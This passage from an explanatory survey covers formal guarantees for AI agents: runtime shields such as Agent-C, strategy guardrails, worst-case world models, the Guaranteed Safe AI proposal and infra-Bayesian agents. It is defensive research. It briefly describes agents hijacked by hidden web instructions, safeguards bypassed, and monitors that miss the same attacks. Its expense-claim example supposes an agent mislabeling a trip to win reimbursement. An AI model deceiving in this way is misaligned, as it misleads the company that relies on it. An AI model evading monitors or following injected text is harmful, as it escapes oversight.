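On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules to 100% for every model. It also slightly increased the share of tasks that the agents completed in compliance with the rules:

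| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

For rules of the form "A before B", a monitor that checks the run so far blocks exactly the same calls as a shield synthesized from a safety game. This is because an agent can always obey such rules by making no more calls, so it can never get trapped. The door robot is different because the environment can cause a violation while the robot stands still, and a monitor would let the robot go to T.

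Duties can also leave an agent with no way to comply. Suppose an agent that installs a program must, before finishing, archive a security scan made before the installation. If it installs the program without a scan, it has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer finish correctly. A monitor that checks only the run so far allows the installation. Analyzing the task as a game reveals the problem before the installation, and a template can supply the advice to run the scan first.

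How often this matters in practice is unclear. Hong and colleagues analyzed the security and safety requirements of three benchmarks for specialized agents and found that fixed rules in software could enforce 74% of them. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the data in a tool call, and no temporal logic. Using a better model was not enough, since 20% of runs on one benchmark still had violations with GPT-5, down from 52% with GPT-4o. But the study was about preventing harm, and a game is needed mainly when the agent must also finish a task. Comparing MENTOR directly with Agent-C would help, but Anand and colleagues did not do so. They say that Agent-C's code was not available, although Kamath and colleagues' paper links to it.

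*LEANGUARD* (2026) focuses on proving that the guard itself works. Its policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The guard uses trusted evidence, such as the state of a database, to decide whether to allow each tool call, and it is proved to allow only calls that the policy permits. If it denies a call, the model can try again, or Lean can repair the call and prove the repair valid.

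### Permitted strategies for business agents

A company may use several agents in one process, each with its own goal. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such processes, using LTL for both the process and the goals. Its guardrails are sets of permitted strategies instead of lists of permitted actions, so they can rule out endless delay. An agent that has to decide a claim may wait at any given step, but it may not follow a strategy of waiting forever.

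The example is a travel expense claim. The traveler submits documents and marks the trip as internal or customer-facing. A manager approves or denies internal claims. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing ones and can approve the claim, deny it or ask for a new submission. The traveler wants approval. The handler wants to approve claims with good documents and deny or return the others. The manager only has to reach a decision.

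Against a worst-case handler and manager, the traveler has only best-effort strategies, because both can deny the claim. But if the traveler can assume that the handler follows a strategy that achieves the handler's own goal, marking the trip as customer-facing is a winning strategy for claims with good documents.

De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish three ways to run such a process. A central designer can choose all the strategies together, or each agent can choose its own, either with explicit assumptions about the others or assuming only that they pursue their goals rationally. When agents choose separately, each agent's strategy has to work with every combination of strategies the others are permitted to choose. In *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) likewise give each agent an LTL goal and assumptions about its peers' strategies,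 which it can use when synthesizing its own strategy.

In the expense example, an agent can exploit such an assumption because the process cannot check whether a trip was customer-facing. The winning strategy is therefore the same for an internal trip, and an agent whose only goal is reimbursement has a reason to mislabel it. A guardrail built from this specification would permit the mislabeling, so the company would have to add a check on the type of trip.

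## Whether a worst-case environment is the right model for AI agents

The door robot mainly has to handle doors that open late or never. An agent that reads email, browses the web and interacts with other agents also encounters people who want it to fail, so its designer has to decide how far to treat the environment as an adversary.

### Opponents who adapt

An engineer could instead estimate how likely each behavior is, but these estimates become unreliable when the environment responds to the agent. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions meant to hijack agents. Once many people let agents handle their money, attackers will write more of these pages and keep the versions that work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the milder example of human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to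 them. A million safe test miles would then no longer show that the next million will be safe. The paper also notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

Worst-case reasoning needs no such probabilities, and its guarantee holds even against an attacker who has spent months studying the controller's code for weaknesses. Suppose a shield lets an agent send money only to accounts on a fixed list. Hostile text may lead the language model to try another account, but the shield blocks the transfer regardless. This doesn't work if the shield has to interpret the text to check the rule, as MENTOR's labeler does, for example.

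### One failure in a thousand steps

Long tasks make small failure rates matter. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To raise this to 99%, the engineer would have to make failures about a hundred times rarer.

If the failures are correlated, the rate per step no longer determines the result. In each row of this table, every step has a 0.1% chance of failure, and there is one failure per run on average:

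| Pattern of failures | Chance of no failure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent | 37% |
| One run in 1,000 fails at every step, the others never fail | 99.9% |
| Every run fails at exactly one step, chosen at random | 0% |

Correlation can thus help a single run, but it makes redundancy less effective. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two components that fail independently, each at most once in n cases, fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent monitors that each miss one attack in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But if both monitors are copies of the same model, or the attacker tests each message against both, they may miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds no protection.

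A worst-case proof holds for all these patterns, provided its model of the environment is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model fails with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this bound is again 37%. The bound holds only if ε limits the chance that the model fails at each step, given that it has been right so far. If ε is only the overall rate per step, the chance of a safe run can be zero, as the last row of the table shows.

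### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose to base AI safety in general on proofs of this kind. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
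- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

In reactive synthesis, the game graph and the assumptions act as the world model, and the guarantees act as the safety specification. Synthesis differs mainly in that it constructs the controller, while a verifier can check an AI built by any method, including a neural network that nobody understands.

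In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from Level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data, to Level 5, which has no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A controller that needs no assumptions about its environment comes closest to Level 5. Most useful tasks need some assumptions, and they expect engineers to mix levels, with strict models of sensors and weaker ones of social behavior.

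They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviors and requiring the verifier to check the specification for all of them, which is how the patrol task treats the door.

In their example, a self-driving car is also prepared for wrong assumptions. The car follows an ordered set of rules, and while it drives, monitors check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, the car switches to a backup system that enforces fewer rules but relies on weaker assumptions.

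### Behaviors that the model leaves out

A proof covers only what its model can express. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the world may be too complex, for example because of chaotic dynamics, for anyone to model accurately enough even in principle. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, add that an agent cannot compute an exact description of its environment, because that environment is the whole world, which includes the agent itself and may include more complex agents. Taking the worst case over a set of models does not solve this if reality is outside the set.

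Practical evidence supports both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that formally verified software running on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. One example is the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system.

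Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must live in a world that is predictable enough to model.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit.

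The reply about dangerous plans is the least convincing. An AI may predict the world with a neural network that nobody can audit, so its success would not show that engineers can write a model they trust. The AI also needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. The point about explicit assumptions is right, but shows only that other approaches share the problem. Including uncertainty in the model helps if engineers can estimate how wrong it might be, which is difficult for errors nobody has thought of.

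Another response is to model less. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues (2022) set out 15 principles for proving AI systems safe, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarize. One is to state requirements for the whole system instead of for each learned component. An engineer can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define which pixels show a pedestrian. The proof then has to connect the two. Seshia and colleagues suggest replacing each neural network with an abstraction that is easier to analyze, and automatically inferring contracts between components that have no specification.

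For the car's planner, the object detector is then part of the environment. The engineer might assume, for example, that the detector never misses the same pedestrian for more than five frames in a row, and prove that under this assumption the car brakes in time. The engineer can test the assumption on recorded drives and monitor related quantities at runtime, but cannot prove it for every street. Seshia and colleagues therefore also want to connect proofs made during design with checks during operation.

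An agent could also learn its own world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction of it for verification. Reinforcement learning would supply the model, and reactive synthesis would reason about it. The proposal cites earlier work in which the abstraction's error can be measured. An error measured on past data may grow when an opponent changes tactics, so a learned model is more useful for predicting friction and battery life than for predicting fraud.

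### Requirements that resist formal statement

Even a perfect world model would not help an engineer who cannot write down what the agent should do. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person. The engineer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

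A measurable substitute for the requirement can make matters worse, because it may match people's judgments in ordinary situations but differ from them when a capable system optimizes for it. This effect is known as Goodhart's law. Learning the requirement from human choices does not fully solve the problem either, because most kinds of data fit several different reward functions, no matter how much data is collected.

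Dalrymple and colleagues answer that many valuable requirements are much simpler. They suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. For harder cases, an engineer can choose a condition sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. AI systems can also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should optimize.

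That last argument is weaker for language-model agents, since developers can train them on examples and written instructions without defining harm. But a formal specification can be used alongside this training. The rule about approved bank accounts is useful even if nobody can specify good financial advice. However, a customer who hears "provably safe" may wrongly assume that the proof covers the advice too.

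### The programme in 2026

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

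The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain these abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million reserved for this work to an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write formal models and proofs and lets people check them.

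Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has canceled a planned second round of projects that would have controlled physical systems, but the first round will run to completion. The programme ends in late 2027.

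ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that modeling the physical world has failed, but the programme will now test such modeling less than planned. Software is an easier case because its world model can consist of conditions on a program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and lists how fast this can happen as an open question.

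### When the safe choice is to do nothing

Designers worried about omissions can allow the environment more behaviors, but then the agent can achieve fewer tasks. If any oncoming driver may swerve at any moment, a car can rule out collisions only by staying parked. Assuming that drivers stay in their lanes lets the car move, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who falls asleep and drifts across. Best-effort strategies relax the standard of success so that the agent can still act. The agent could also learn which behaviors it has to guard against.

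Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that combines such learning with worst-case choice. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each environment it considers, updates these probabilities as it learns, and maximizes its expected reward. If the true environment is not among those it considers, the agent can become confident in a wrong one. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore want agents to learn and rely on properties of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", without having to know everything else about it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of environments that share such a property, and the agent judges each policy by its expected reward in the worst environment in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks this environment "Murphy".

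*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working implementation of such agents. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Lever 1 gives one point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism can change both probabilities in every round. The worst-case probabilities are 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2, so the agent always chooses lever 2, even if lever 1 has given points more often, because the mechanism could lower lever 1's probability once the agent switches to it.

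The infra-Bayesian agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents, but these were weak baselines because each started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose lever 2.

A second test measures how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first lever occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret is relative to the best policy for the true world.

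| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected a safe world. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. Choosing the worse lever loses 0.4 points per round on average, so its regret of 39.6 equals 99 such choices, but it avoided the rare catastrophes. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the designer trusts the 1% estimate, and attackers can make such an estimate wrong.

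An infra-Bayesian agent can assign probabilities to hypotheses, each a set of possible environments, so it does not have to prepare for every environment at once. Suppose the door robot only has to reach I once. It assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that the door opens at least once every ten steps, and 10% to the hypothesis that the door may do anything. Crossing at the first opportunity succeeds in every environment of the first hypothesis and fails in the worst environment of the second, so its value is 0.9. Staying outside has a value of 0. The robot therefore waits for the door to open and crosses, even though no strategy guarantees success.

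### Infra-Bayesian choice and reactive synthesis

Let E be a set of environments. Reactive synthesis with the requirement φ asks whether

there is a strategy f such that, for every e in E, the run of f in e satisfies φ.

An infra-Bayesian agent with the single hypothesis E looks for the policy π that maximizes

the minimum, over all e in E, of the expected reward of π in e.

Ordinary synthesis and the infra-Bayesian approach both fix the policy before the environment, and neither needs probabilities for the environments in E. They coincide when policies and environments are deterministic and a run earns 1 if it satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. The best worst-case reward is then 1 exactly when the specification is realizable. If it is unrealizable, every policy has a worst-case reward of 0, and the infra-Bayesian agent gets no more guidance than ordinary synthesis provides.

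An infra-Bayesian agent's rewards can take many values, and the agent averages them over chance events within each environment, so it can accept a small risk in exchange for a large benefit. Ordinary synthesis rejects any strategy that fails on even one allowed run.

Liveness assumptions are harder to express. The sets in infra-Bayesianism are closed, which means that if a sequence of environments in the set converges, its limit is in the set too. For example, a door that stays shut for the first n steps and then opens in every step satisfies GF open, but as n grows, such doors approach one that never opens. A closed set that contains them all must also contain the door that never opens, so it cannot represent the assumption that the door keeps opening. The engineer would have to assume a deadline, such as one opening every ten steps, or a minimum probability of opening in each step.

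**Learning.** A synthesized controller responds to its inputs, but its assumptions stay the same until someone revises them. An infra-Bayesian agent shifts its confidence between hypotheses as it learns. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this as a repeated game. The adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a known class. In each round, the learner chooses an action x, and the adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows for x. If v(x) is the worst expected reward for x under the true hypothesis and V is the largest v(x), the regret after T rounds is

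T·V − the learner's expected total reward.

The learner thus competes with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but cannot predict what the adversary will do within it.

Updating on evidence requires some care when worst cases and averages mix. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The environment is one of two, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is never worse, so only the answer to heads is in question:

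| Answer if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the best plan is always to say "tails". But if the coin shows heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of how much the possibility of the coin landing tails contributed to the plan's expected reward before the flip. That outcome had a probability of one half and would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so it contributed 0.5 and 0.25. Adding these amounts to what each answer can still earn gives the table's values again. Reactive synthesis doesn't need such a record, because a winning strategy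 has to succeed on every run, and success on one run cannot make up for failure on another.

An algorithm can always solve LTL synthesis, though it can take doubly exponential time. Infra-Bayesian learning has efficient algorithms only for special cases so far. Kosoy and Pathak give one whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. It requires that the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space, that rewards are linear, and that each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the adversary does its worst within that hypothesis.

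Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as having the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball. In that case, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot find the best action efficiently unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

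*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for a wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but does not address running time. The program by Aryal and colleagues handles only problems in which the agent's situation never changes, so it could not yet control the door robot, whose options depend on where it stands.
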